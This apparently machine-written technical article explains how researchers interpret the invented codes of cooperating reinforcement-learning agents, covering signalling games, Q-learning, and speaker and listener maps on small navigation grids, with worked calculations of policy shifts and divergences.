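# Interpreting what communicated words mean to cooperating agents by mapping their learned policies

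## Background: agents that invent their own words

Emergent communication is a code that artificial agents develop during training because it helps them earn reward. A programmer gives the agents symbols to send one another without assigning them meanings, and the agents work out how to use them by trial and error. Interpreting the code means finding out what each symbol means to the agents. One method holds a symbol fixed, places the agent that receives it at every point of a map, and records which action the agent prefers at each point. Other methods look for patterns in the symbols themselves or try to translate them into a human language.

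Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications in this field. They trace it to a simple game devised by the philosopher David Lewis and date its recent growth to 2016–2018, when researchers turned from hand-built simulations to agents that learn from reward. The agent that sends a word is the speaker, and the one that receives it is the listener. Many papers call them sender and receiver, and call the word a message or signal.

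A speaker and a listener are trying to get the listener to a goal on a grid of 25 squares. The speaker sees the goal but cannot move. The listener can step up, down, left or right and knows which square it is on, but it cannot see the goal. At the start of each round the speaker sends one word from a list of four, and both agents earn a reward if the listener reaches the goal. Agents learned a task of this kind in *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020). Early in training the words are noise and the listener wanders. Later the listener sets off in a sensible direction as soon as it receives the word, so the word has become useful. The four words cannot each name a single square, because if the goal can be on any of the 25 squares, at least one word must cover seven or more. A word might instead stand for a region, a direction or a route.

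### The signalling game

Lewis's game, from his 1969 book *Convention*, is a minimal model of this situation. Its smallest version has two states of the world, two words and two acts. Each state occurs with probability one half. The speaker sees the state and sends a word, and the listener sees only the word and picks an act. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get a reward of 1 for a right act and 0 for a wrong one.

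Each player has four possible rules, which Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, writes out in full. Pairing every speaker's rule with every listener's rule gives sixteen combinations, with these average rewards:

| Speaker's rule | Listener: word 1 → act 1, word 2 → act 2 | Listener: word 1 → act 2, word 2 → act 1 | Listener: always act 1 | Listener: always act 2 |
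|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → word 1, state 2 → word 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1 → word 2, state 2 → word 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always word 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always word 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations earn the full reward. Word 1 stands for state 1 in one and state 2 in the other, and nothing in the words or the world favours either. Lewis called such perfect codes signalling systems. As Skyrms points out, shuffling the words of a working code gives another equally good code, so with three states and three words there are six perfect codes, and with ten of each there are more than three million. An outsider therefore cannot tell what a word means by looking at it, and nothing leads two teams that train separately to the same code.

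In this sense, a word's meaning is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Lewis's analysis, on which a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is the standard example. Either side of the road would do, but once everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by switching. Similarly, if the speaker in the table swaps its two words and the listener doesn't change, the pair's result drops from 1 to 0.

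The game also has worse equilibria. If the speaker always sends word 1 and the listener always does act 1, the pair earns one half, and neither can do better by changing its own rule alone. Game theorists call this pooling. Skyrms reports that when the two states are equally likely, a standard model of evolution leads almost every starting population to a perfect code. This is no longer guaranteed if one state is much more probable than the other, or if the game has three states, three words and three acts. In the three-state game, a population can get stuck on a code that uses one word for two states and leaves another word unused. Anyone interpreting an invented code should therefore expect some ambiguous words and some unused ones.

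Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses urns to explain how reward alone can build a code. The speaker has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked with words. The listener has an urn for each word, filled with balls marked with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and players choose by drawing at random. Suppose the state is 1, the speaker draws word 1 and the listener draws act 1. Both get a reward, and each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. Two of the three balls in the speaker's state 1 urn now carry word 1, so the chance of sending that word in that state has risen from one half to two thirds. The listener is likewise more likely to respond to word 1 with act 1. A few lucky early draws can tip the pair towards one code, which later successes reinforce.

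### Learning from reward

Drawing balls from urns is a very simple case of reinforcement learning, the method used in nearly all current work on emergent communication. At each step, an agent receives an observation (on the grid, the listener observes its own square and the word), takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into a probability for each action. Training changes the policy to increase the reward.

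Many of these agents choose actions using action values, also called Q-values. An action value is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, shrinking by a discount factor with each step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the step that reaches the goal is worth 1, the step before it 0.9 and the step before that 0.81. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, will therefore follow a shortest path if its estimates are right.

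They are wrong to begin with. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual rule for correcting them, known as Q-learning:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here h is what the agent has observed and done so far, a is the action it took, r is the reward it then received, and γ is the discount factor. The term with "max" is the value of the best action a′ available at the next step, when the history has grown to h′. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct. For example, if a listener next to the goal values the winning step at 0 and α is 0.1, one success moves the estimate to 0.1, a second to 0.19, and further successes bring it close to 1. Squares further from the goal then get their values from squares nearer to it.

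A greedy agent with bad estimates would keep repeating its first mistakes, so agents also explore. Under the most common scheme, epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Researchers often lower ε during training, and they can set it to zero afterwards to see which actions the agent prefers.

On all but the smallest problems, a neural network replaces the table of values. It takes an observation as input and outputs a value for each action. Anyone with access to a listener's network can therefore enter any square on the grid with any word and read off four values, one for each direction, even if that combination never came up in play. Sending a word is also an action, so a speaker's network can give a value for each word at each goal.

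### Several learners, each with part of the view

When several agents learn together, each sees only part of the world, a condition called partial observability. Amato sets out the standard model, in which each agent acts only on its own observations and the team receives a single shared reward. Since one observation seldom contains all the information an agent needs, agents usually keep some memory of what they have seen and done. A listener's response to a word can then depend on that memory as well as on the word.

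Partial observability also makes communication useful. If agents could send unlimited messages instantly and without penalty, Amato notes, the best policy would be for every agent to share everything it observed at every step. Each message would then be a copy of an observation and easy to interpret. Agents with four words and 25 goals have to choose which differences to express, and an interpreter has to work out what they chose.

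The other change is that each learner is part of its partners' environment. A listener may begin to go left on word 1 just as the speaker starts using word 1 for something else. The learning problem therefore changes as the partners learn, which researchers call non-stationarity, and this can prevent Q-learning from settling. Ties between equally good options are also difficult, as in Amato's example of two agents that must both pick the first option or both pick the second. Each agent's own action values are equal for the two options, so the agent cannot use them to predict which one its partner will take. The two perfect codes of the signalling game are tied in the same way, and the agents' history together decides between them.

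### Words, vectors and roles

Some agents send discrete words, each a symbol from a fixed list, while others send a continuous message, a vector of numbers that can take any value. Two early algorithms from 2016 show the difference. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), an agent separately picks the action and the word with the highest value, and it learns only from reward. In Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), the agents exchange real numbers during training, so corrections to the listener's network can flow back through the message into the speaker's network. After training, the agents round those numbers to discrete words.

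Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, argue that a continuous channel in effect turns the agents into one large network, since each gains access to the other's internal states. In their view, only a discrete bottleneck makes such a system truly multi-agent. A discrete channel also helps with interpretation, because a researcher can test a short list of words one at a time instead of having to choose which continuous vectors to test.

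Continuous messages have since spread well beyond small games. Language-model agents normally write to each other in text, but *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys newer work in which they instead send the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes. More than fifteen methods of doing this already exist. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) takes measures of communication that researchers developed for invented codes and adapts them to these vectors.

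Designs also differ in which agents speak and which listen. On the grid, one agent only speaks and the other only listens. In other designs every agent does both, and unlike a person, such an agent may use different codes for speaking and listening. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which one agent knew about a fruit, the other knew about two tools, and together they had to choose the better tool for that fruit. The agents took the two roles at random each round, yet each developed different words for the same things depending on its role.

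### Three questions about a word

Asking what an invented word means raises at least three questions, and a good answer to one can be a wrong answer to another. The questions are what makes a speaker send the word, how the word affects a listener, and whether the agents agree about it.

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) define the informational content of a word as the probabilities of the various states once the word has been sent. These probabilities depend on the speaker's rule and on how often each state comes up. In the two-state game, when a speaker with a one-to-one rule sends the word for state 1, the probability of state 1 rises from one half to one. The actual trigger for a word can be very different from what a human observer would guess. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to tell apart photographs from about 500 categories,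 such as dogs and cars. When experimenters replaced the photographs with random visual noise, the agents communicated about the noise nearly as well. Their words had never meant "dog" or "car", and probably tracked some shallow visual difference between the images.

A word's effect on the listener is separate from the information it carries. Where the table shows zeros, the speaker's word identifies the state perfectly, but the listener does the wrong thing every time. Shea and colleagues use a similar case to show that informational content is the same whether the listener's acts are the best possible or the worst. A listener may also ignore a word completely, however informative it is. Researchers therefore measure positive signalling and positive listening separately. Positive signalling is a statistical link between an agent's words and what it observes or does, and positive listening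 is a change in behaviour caused by received words.

Agreement on what words mean is harder to verify, because agents can succeed at the task without it. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, take turns speaking. Ann sends "red" for state 1 and "blue" for state 2, while Bob uses the same words the other way round. Each has learned to act correctly on the other's words, so the pair never fails, yet Ann would respond to her own "red" with the act for state 2. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found that some agents settle into arrangements of this kind when they share no observations beyond the word and the reward. These agents scored perfectly with their usual partners but could not coordinate successfully with new ones.

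When a team of agents fails, its score doesn't show whether the speaker sent the wrong word or the listener misread the right one. Engineers need to know which happened because the two faults require different repairs. People also need to understand agents' messages to monitor them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) observes that agents shape their codes for efficiency and compression, without regard for human readers, and that the resulting opacity limits what people can debug or supervise. Many researchers also hope for agents that talk with people. Hidden misunderstandings matter more in these mixed groups, which Kondylidis and colleagues had in mind when designing their experiment, because people and machines perceive the world so differently. Work on interpretation has lagged behind these needs, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*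 (2026) notes that the interpretation of agents' messages has not been studied extensively.

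## How to map what a word does to an agent's choices

After training their agents, Kajić and colleagues drew two kinds of map of the 25-square grids. A speaker map shows which word the speaker sends for each goal, which helps explain what makes it send a word. A listener map shows how a word affects the listener by plotting which way it prefers to go from each square when that word is held fixed. Both maps take little compute. In an open room with four words, the speaker's network has to run 24 times and the listener's 100 times.

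### Speaker maps

To make a speaker map, a researcher turns off exploration, so that the speaker always sends the word with the highest value. The speaker's input is a row of 25 numbers, with a 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The researcher enters each goal in turn, records the word with the highest value, and colours the goal's square according to that word. The listener's starting square stays blank because the goal is never there.

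Squares of the same colour are goals that the speaker doesn't tell apart. One map covers this speaker's whole policy because the speaker sees only the goal. If it could also see the listener, we would need a separate map for each position of the listener.

A single colour doesn't show how close the second-highest value came, so recording all the values is useful. Researchers can also draw the map in the other direction, from words to places. Nakamura, Taniguchi and Taniguchi (2023), in *Control as Probabilistic Inference as an Emergent Communication Mechanism*, did this for two agents that had to reach their goals on a 2×4 grid without colliding. For each message, they plotted the probability of each agent being on each of the eight squares. Some messages stood for both agents being in the same place, which meant a collision, and others for the agents being in different places. On the 25-square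 grid, a word that covers seven equally likely goals would give each a probability of one seventh.

### Listener maps

A listener map takes a few more steps:

1. Choose a word and keep it fixed.
2. Enter the word and a square into the listener's network, as if the listener were standing there.
3. Record the output for every action: four action values, or four probabilities if the network produces those.
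4. Draw an arrow on the square for the action with the highest output.
5. Repeat for every square, and then start a new map for the next word.

The researcher can also trace a route by following the arrows from the listener's usual starting square. This listener has no memory, so it does the same thing every time it comes back to a square. Once a route returns to a square, it will loop forever, and the researcher can stop drawing. With 25 squares, a route must reach the goal, hit a wall or start to repeat within 25 moves. Routes can be easier to interpret than separate arrows. In an open room with four words, Kajić and colleagues found routes that swept through a whole region of possible goals, a pattern that is hard to spot one square at a time.

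Keeping the word fixed along the route matches this task, in which the speaker sends one word per round and the listener keeps seeing it. If the speaker could send a new word at every step, the route would only show what happens when the speaker keeps repeating the same word. The number of maps also grows quickly when several speakers send words at once. Five speakers with two words each can produce 32 combinations, each of which needs its own listener map. If the listener has memory, the researcher also has to choose what it remembers.

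### From arrows to preferences

An arrow shows only the most probable action. A listener that goes up with probability 0.97 gets the same arrow as one that goes up with probability 0.26 and takes the other three actions with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The arrow also doesn't show whether the word affected the choice, since a listener may go up from a certain square whatever word it receives.

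To isolate the word's contribution, a researcher can compare the listener's policy under that word with its average policy over all the words. Write π(a|x,m) for the probability that the listener takes action a on square x after word m, and p(m) for how often the speaker sends m. The average policy on that square is

π̄(a|x) = Σ p(m′) π(a|x,m′)

where the sum runs over all words m′. The shift that word m causes is the difference:

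shift(a|x,m) = π(a|x,m) − π̄(a|x)

There is one shift for each action, and together they add up to zero, because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. A single number for the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(x,m) = Σ π(a|x,m) · ln [ π(a|x,m) / π̄(a|x) ]

This sum is over the actions. The divergence is zero if the policy after the word is the same as the average policy, and positive otherwise. It is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

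The formula comes from work on training agents rather than interpreting them. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents extra reward for causal influence on others. To measure one agent's influence on another, they replaced the first agent's action or message with alternatives, averaged the second agent's resulting policies, and measured how far its actual policy diverged from that average. Other measures of divergence also worked, so this particular one isn't essential.

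Suppose a listener can receive two equally frequent words, A and B, and on one square it has these probabilities:

| | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After word A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After word B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Shift caused by A | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Shift caused by B | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

Word A moves 0.3 of probability from right to up. Down and left keep their probabilities and contribute nothing to the divergence, which is

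0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 − 0.139 = 0.253 nats, or 0.37 bits.

On another square, the listener has probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after either word. The average is therefore the same distribution, so every shift is zero and so is the divergence. The listener map for A has an identical upward arrow on both squares, but the word causes it only on the first, because on the second the listener favors going up after either word.

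Averaged over the words, the divergence in bits equals the mutual information between word and action on that square, which is how much an observer could learn about the word by watching one move. The maximum is one bit for two equally frequent words, so at 0.37 bits an observer learns a little over a third of the information needed to identify the word. The maximum is higher for larger vocabularies, such as two bits for four equally frequent words.

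### Tables that pool all the places together

Some papers report which actions a listener prefers after each word, but not where it prefers them. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) reports how often a navigating agent took each action after each of three symbols. The agent moved forward 43.9% of the time after the first symbol, 52.2% after the second and 63.4% after the third. It turned right more often than left after the first symbol, and left more often than right after the second. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) uses bar plots based on 500 episodes to show which actions accompanied each message from a guiding agent. One message always accompanied the same action.

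These displays are more informative than a list of top actions, but they mix the effect of a word with the effect of the situations in which the agent receives it. An agent that tends to receive the third symbol in long corridors will often go forward after that symbol, even if it ignores the symbol. A listener map avoids this problem because it compares words on the same square. Pooling can also make opposite effects in different places cancel out.

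### Agents that output action values

Many listeners output action values instead of probabilities, and raw values are hard to compare across a map. Suppose a word always stands for the same goal and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the earlier example. On the square just below the goal, going up is worth 1 and each of the other three moves is worth 0.81. Two squares further down, going up is worth 0.81 and the other moves about 0.66. The best move on the lower square has the same value as the worst moves on the upper one, though the listener should go up from both.

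Subtracting the average solves this. The centred action value is

Q̃(x,m,a) = Q(x,m,a) − mean of Q(x,m,b) over all actions b

On the upper square the mean is 0.858, so the centred values are about +0.14 for up and −0.05 for each of the other actions. On the lower square they are about +0.12 and −0.04. The two squares now look alike, as they should. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built this subtraction into a network in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they point out that it doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so the arrows stay the same.

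In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use centred values to decide what a speaker with only four symbols should communicate. They reason that a listener's decision depends on the differences between its action values, not their overall level. They prove that the squared distance between two sets of centred values depends only on the gaps between pairs of actions, so centring discards nothing that affects the choice. They take the mean over legal actions only, which matters where walls block some moves. They also divide by the standard deviation of all the values, which would help in comparing maps from agents whose values have different scales.

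A researcher can calculate a word's shift from centred values as with probabilities, by subtracting the average over words. The overall level of the values, which centring removes, can still be useful. If one word stands for "up, close by" and another for "up, far away", the arrows match and the centred values nearly match, but all the raw values are higher after the first word. The raw values show that the listener has learned a difference between the words that doesn't affect its next move.

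To calculate a divergence, the researcher first has to turn the values into probabilities. The usual method is the softmax:

π(a|x,m) = exp(Q(x,m,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(x,m,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best action, and it can greatly change the map. Suppose word A stands for a goal one step up and word B for a goal one step to the right. For each word, the best action is worth 1 and each of the others is worth 0.81.

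| Temperature | Probability of the preferred move | Divergence for word A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.002 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.24 nats |
| 0.01 | more than 0.99 | 0.69 nats |

The listener and its values are the same in every row, but the word seems to have almost no effect in the first row and the largest possible effect in the last. An agent that learned with epsilon-greedy exploration has no temperature, so none of these rows is the correct one for it. For such agents, it is safer to map the centred values. If a divergence is needed, the temperature should be the same for every square and word, and be given in the caption. Agents that output probabilities don't have this problem, because those probabilities are the policy they learned.

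### What to compare the word with

The average over words is a sensible default, but it depends on how often the speaker sends each word. If the speaker in the worked example sends A 90% of the time, the average policy becomes 0.64 up and 0.16 right, with down and left still at 0.1. The shift for A shrinks from 0.3 to 0.06 and its divergence falls from 0.253 to 0.016 nats, while the divergence for B rises to 0.85. The listener responds to both words as before, but A looks weak because it now makes up most of the average. Equal weights are therefore better for comparing the effects of words, though actual frequencies are better for working out how much a listener's moves reveal in normal play.

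The analyst must also choose whether to weight words by their frequency over the whole game or on each square. Jaques and colleagues weight each alternative by how likely it is in the situation at hand, which can exaggerate some effects on a map. A word that sends the listener up and to the left will rarely be in force at the bottom right, so it gets almost no weight in the average there and can show a huge divergence from it. The map would then show the largest effects where the listener has the least experience of the word.

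Another option is to compare the word with one other word picked at random. In the worked example this means comparing A with B, which doubles the shift to 0.6 and raises the divergence to 1.17 nats. With a larger vocabulary the result depends on which word is drawn, and averaging over many draws is much like comparing with the average word. Random comparisons are even riskier for continuous messages, because a random vector may be unlike anything the network has processed before. The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes a change to a network's internal numbers that made the agent ignore its goal. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's behaviour somewhat incoherent. A policy in that state is a poor baseline, since almost anything will look different from it.

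Comparing a listener's choices with and without a word is difficult if the listener always received one in training, because it never learned what to do without one. Replacing the word with zeros gives the network an unfamiliar input. Sun and colleagues designed a listener that avoids this problem. It adds two sets of values, one based on its own observations and one that corrects them using the messages, and it leaves out the correction when no message has arrived. Because messages arrive one step late, the listener starts each training episode without any, so it learns values for acting without a message. These still aren't the values of an agent trained without a channel, because the two sets were learned together.

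Kajić and colleagues trained a baseline that could be used to check all of these. Its speaker sent random words, so the listener's best strategy was to ignore them and search every square. Any differences between that listener's maps for different words must come from chance in training. If a normal listener's maps differ no more than that, the differences are not evidence of what the words mean to it.

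### Arrows that hide near-ties

An agent's best and second-best actions often have nearly equal estimated values. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the video game Seaquest, the average gap between the two was about 0.04, while the average value of a state was about 15. A tiny error in the estimates can therefore reverse an arrow on the map.

Navigation grids also produce exact ties between moves. If the goal is two squares up and one to the left, the listener can begin with either move and still take a shortest path. Kajić and colleagues counted 64 shortest paths from the centre of their open room to its 24 other squares, compared with 14 in the most restrictive layout. If the learned values were correct, tied moves would have equal values, so rounding errors would decide many of the arrows in an open room. A second training run could easily reverse those arrows, and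 the reversal would not be evidence about the word's meaning.

One remedy is to shade each arrow by the gap between the two best actions. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) divide this gap by the size of the average action value to make it easier to compare across scales. This relative gap is about 22% on the square just below the goal in the earlier example and roughly 0.3% for the Seaquest figures. The measure is best used for comparisons within a single agent, because a wide gap may reflect the design of the network as much as the clarity of the choice. When Nagarajan and colleagues added one layer with no trainable parameters to a standard network, the relative gap grew in most of 57 Atari games.

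Another remedy is to draw the whole set of preferences. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* for an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The agent receives no words, but the method would apply directly to a listener. They ran the network at every square and drew an arrow whose horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and whose vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. A long arrow means a firm preference, and a short one means a weak or divided preference. They drew one map of the normal network, one of the network after a change to its internal numbers, and one of the difference. If a word replaced the internal change, the third map would show how the word shifted the listener's preferences.

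These arrows lose some information too. An agent that goes up half the time and down half the time gets an arrow of zero length, as does one that moves completely at random. Maps of differences can also mislead. In the worked example, the difference arrow for word A points up and to the left, but the leftward part comes entirely from a drop in the probability of going right, since A has no effect on the probability of going left. Four small bars on each square, one per action, would avoid the problem but make the picture busier.

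Routes have a similar weakness, because following only the top arrow in each square ignores how close the other arrows were. Mini and colleagues instead coloured each square by how readily the agent would go straight there from the start. They took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the path, so that squares don't score low merely for being far away. A path of four steps, each with a probability of 0.7, scores 0.7. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.43. Their mazes have a single direct path to each square. In an open room, a researcher would have to combine many paths, for example by repeatedly sampling the listener's moves from its probabilities and counting where it ends up.

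### Squares the listener rarely visited

A listener map for a word has an arrow on every square, even where the listener had little chance to learn what to do after receiving that word. In Kajić and colleagues' training set-up, some combinations of word and square had very little data. The listener always started in the centre, and each episode ended at the goal or at random, with an average length of 3, 5 or 10 steps depending on the setting. Between 1% and 15% of the listener's moves were random exploration.

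The listener may get very little training data for squares far from where a word usually leads it. As a rough calculation, suppose it explores 10% of the time and one of four equally frequent words leads it towards the top left. The chance of any particular move other than the preferred one is 0.025. Walking straight to the bottom-right corner takes four such moves, which can be ordered in six ways, so it happens about twice in a million attempts. Training lasted 20 million steps, or about two million ten-step episodes. About half a million of those would use this word, so the listener would walk directly to that corner about once during training. The listener does wander more early in training, when its preferences are unsettled, but the speaker may then be using the word for something else.

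An arrow in that corner is mostly extrapolation. The network learned about the corner from visits under other words and about the word from visits to other squares, and its output is some blend of the two. The arrow may be a reasonable guess, but reward hasn't shaped it.

A reader also can't pick out such arrows by their appearance, because behaviour outside the training conditions can be orderly and still differ from what the training was meant to teach. Mini and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner region, then tested it with the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the agent went to the cheese, and in others it walked competently to the top right, where the cheese used to be. Predictions of which it would do, based on three measures of distance, were right in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

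Words, like squares, can be rare. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of agents that learn to communicate, in which the speaker sometimes sends words at random. If the speaker never uses a word except at random, the listener's response to it settles close to one half, a middling default. On the grid, the equivalent would be a general search for a goal that could be anywhere. The listener map for such a word could then show an orderly route around the room, which a researcher might mistake for a meaning such as "look everywhere".

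For these reasons, a listener map should come with a count of how often the listener was on each square under that word. Counts from late in training are the most useful, since the code has settled by then. The map can show them by fading the arrows on squares with few visits. Sun and colleagues make a similar adjustment numerically in a table of average action values, where each entry combines a type of speaker input with a type of listener situation. They pull entries with little data towards a broader average. If every action is legal, an entry based on 32 samples ends up halfway between its own average and the broader one, and an entry based on four samples keeps only 11% of its own. A map could use the same weights to set how dark each arrow is.

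A map from one training run may partly reflect chance, and visit counts don't show how much. The 15 speaker maps that Kajić and colleagues print for a single speaker and listener come from 15 experiments, each with a different combination of layout and vocabulary size, so a reader can't tell how much two runs of the same experiment would differ. Researchers can't average the maps from several runs as they are, because each team attaches its words to different things. With four words there are only 24 ways to relabel one team's vocabulary, so a researcher can try them all, keep the one that best matches another team's speaker map, and then count how often the arrows agree. The divergence on each square, averaged over the words, doesn't depend on which word is which, so a researcher can average it across runs without relabeling to find the squares where words regularly change what listeners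 do.

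## What the maps showed in small navigation tasks

The 25-square task is small enough that one can work out a good code by hand and check the agents' maps against it. Kajić and colleagues built five layouts that differ only in where the walls are: Pong, Four room, Two room, Flower and Empty room. The speaker's input contained nothing about which squares are neighbours, so any tidy pattern on a speaker map must come from what earned reward. Slow routes tended to earn less reward, because a round could end at random before the listener reached the goal.

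Teams had between one and five speakers, and each speaker chose its word without seeing the others' words. The number of messages a team could send is the number of words per speaker raised to the power of the number of speakers. Sixteen possible messages, for example, could come from one speaker with 16 words, two with four each or four with two each. The number of possible messages ranged from 3 to 64. The analysis covers about 180,000 experiments, all with the learning and exploration rates that worked best.

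As a benchmark, Kajić and colleagues also trained a single agent that saw the goal and moved there itself. The teams did about as well as this agent, and in every layout except the Empty room they often learned faster. The difference in speed may not mean much, because the lack of tuning seemed to hurt the single agent more.

### How many words were enough

The teams' average return rose with each added message and then levelled off, at about four messages in Pong and at eight or nine in the Two room and Empty room layouts, where the pattern was clearest. This is far fewer than one word per goal. One word can serve several goals without loss if they all lie on one shortest route, because the listener passes through the nearer goals on its way to the furthest. The agents therefore need only as many words as the minimum number of shortest routes that together cover every goal.

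| Layout | Shortest paths from the centre, counted over all goals | Routes needed to cover every goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | 4 |
| Four room | 22 | 8 |
| Two room | 32 | 8 |
| Flower | 44 | 8 |
| Empty room | 64 | 8 |

In the Empty room, it takes at least eight shortest routes from the centre to cover every square, because eight squares are exactly two steps away and each route passes through only one of them. Eight routes are enough because each can continue to a different one of the eight squares three steps away, and four can then go on to the corners. In Pong, the listener goes left or right from the centre and then up or down a corridor, which gives four routes.

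With only three or four messages, teams came closer to the best possible return in layouts with fewer shortest paths (a correlation of 0.42). Kajić and colleagues suggest that walls help by leaving the listener fewer ways to go. The advantage of having fewer shortest paths shrank as they added messages and eventually reversed.

In Pong, returns fell when teams had more than five messages. Kajić and colleagues don't explain this. Extra messages may slow learning because agents get less practice with each one. The curves also average over teams with different numbers of speakers, so some of the change at higher message totals could come from difficulty coordinating several speakers.

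### Regions, sweeps and routes

The speaker maps for single speakers generally showed connected regions in which all the goals shared a word. With three words, one word in Pong covered the squares to the left of the centre, and one in the Two room layout covered those to the right. With four words, the regions matched the rooms of the Four room layout and divided the Flower and Empty room layouts into equal, symmetrical areas.

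Connected regions make sense for a listener that has to walk. If one word covered two opposite corners, the listener would have to cross the room between them, passing squares that belong to other words. The regions are therefore good evidence that the code suited the listener's movements, but weaker evidence that either agent represents regions, since the same pattern would appear if each word triggered a route.

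In the Empty room with four words, the listener visited every square in the matching region once before it began to loop. Kajić and colleagues describe this strategy of following a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits each square exactly once, as optimal for so few words.

A short calculation supports these findings. Four words give four routes, which can reach at most four new goals at each step. Covering the 24 goals therefore takes at least six steps, and reaching a goal takes at least 3.5 steps on average. The listener achieves this average if each word sends it through a different set of six squares. If the listener knew the goal, the average would be 2.5 steps, and if it had to search without help, the average would be at least 12.5. Four words can thus save nine of the ten steps that knowing the goal would save, and going from four words to eight can save at most one more.

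With nine words, most words marked goals along the same shortest path. A few marked a single square, including two in the Four room layout and three in the Two room layout. Kajić and colleagues saw a growing preference for one word per location as the vocabulary grew. They compare the codes to the ways people give directions, such as "turn left and go down that way" in Pong or a series of single steps in the Empty room. The codes took these forms only when words were scarce, so the kinds of word used in a layout could vary with the size of the vocabulary.

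### Why three words can leave goals unreachable

Pong needs four routes, so with three words at least one word has to cover two of them. Suppose one word covers the whole left corridor. On hearing it, the listener enters the corridor and has to turn up or down. If it turns up and finds nothing, it should come back and try the other end, but it has no memory, so it turns up again whenever it returns to the junction. It reaches the lower part only when exploration makes it take a random step.

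Kajić and colleagues conclude that such a listener can never take the shortest path to every goal. Memory alone wouldn't fix that, because no listener can tell from the word which end to try first. But memory would let the listener find the goal by searching one end and then the other.

This case also shows that a speaker map is not enough to interpret a word. The speaker map suggests that Pong means "left of the centre", but the listener reliably searches only part of that area, so someone who saw only the speaker map would overestimate what the word conveys to the listener.

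### Two speakers and the claim of compositional structure

When two speakers had two words each, they tended to divide the grid along different axes. In the Pong example, one speaker used its words for up and down, and the other for left and right. The speakers shared only the reward. Kajić and colleagues describe the result as a basic form of compositional structure, in which a message's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts, as "upper left" combines "upper" and "left".

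The two speakers had to divide the grid differently, because if both had split it into up and down, their words together would have distinguished only two areas instead of four. But they didn't have to split it cleanly along the two axes. The second speaker could have used one word for the upper left and lower right, and its other word for the upper right and lower left. Combined with "up" or "down" from the first speaker, these words would also have identified all four quarters, but neither would have meant a direction by itself. The printed maps show the simpler split along the two axes, which is some evidence for the claim.

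Much of the structure came from the design, though. The researchers set each message at two words, each chosen by a separate agent. The listener's network also received the words through separate inputs, which may favour codes where each word has a consistent effect. Kajić and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed number of words limits what the code can express. A single speaker that divided its own messages into reusable parts would be stronger evidence that agents can develop such structure themselves.

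The published examples for two speakers are all speaker maps, so they don't show whether the listener moves upwards when it receives "up", whatever the other speaker sends. A more demanding test would keep goals out of one quarter during training and then send the listener the combination of words for that quarter. If the listener went to the right place, it would have combined the words instead of learning four separate messages.

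### Scrambling one speaker out of five

Kajić and colleagues tested whether all speakers matter equally by taking trained teams with five speakers and replacing one speaker's word with a random word from its vocabulary. They ran 1,000 rounds for each speaker with exploration turned off. Performance dropped by 28% to 88%, depending on the speaker. In a few of the teams with the largest drops, they found one dominant speaker that used one word for half the grid and its other word for the other half.

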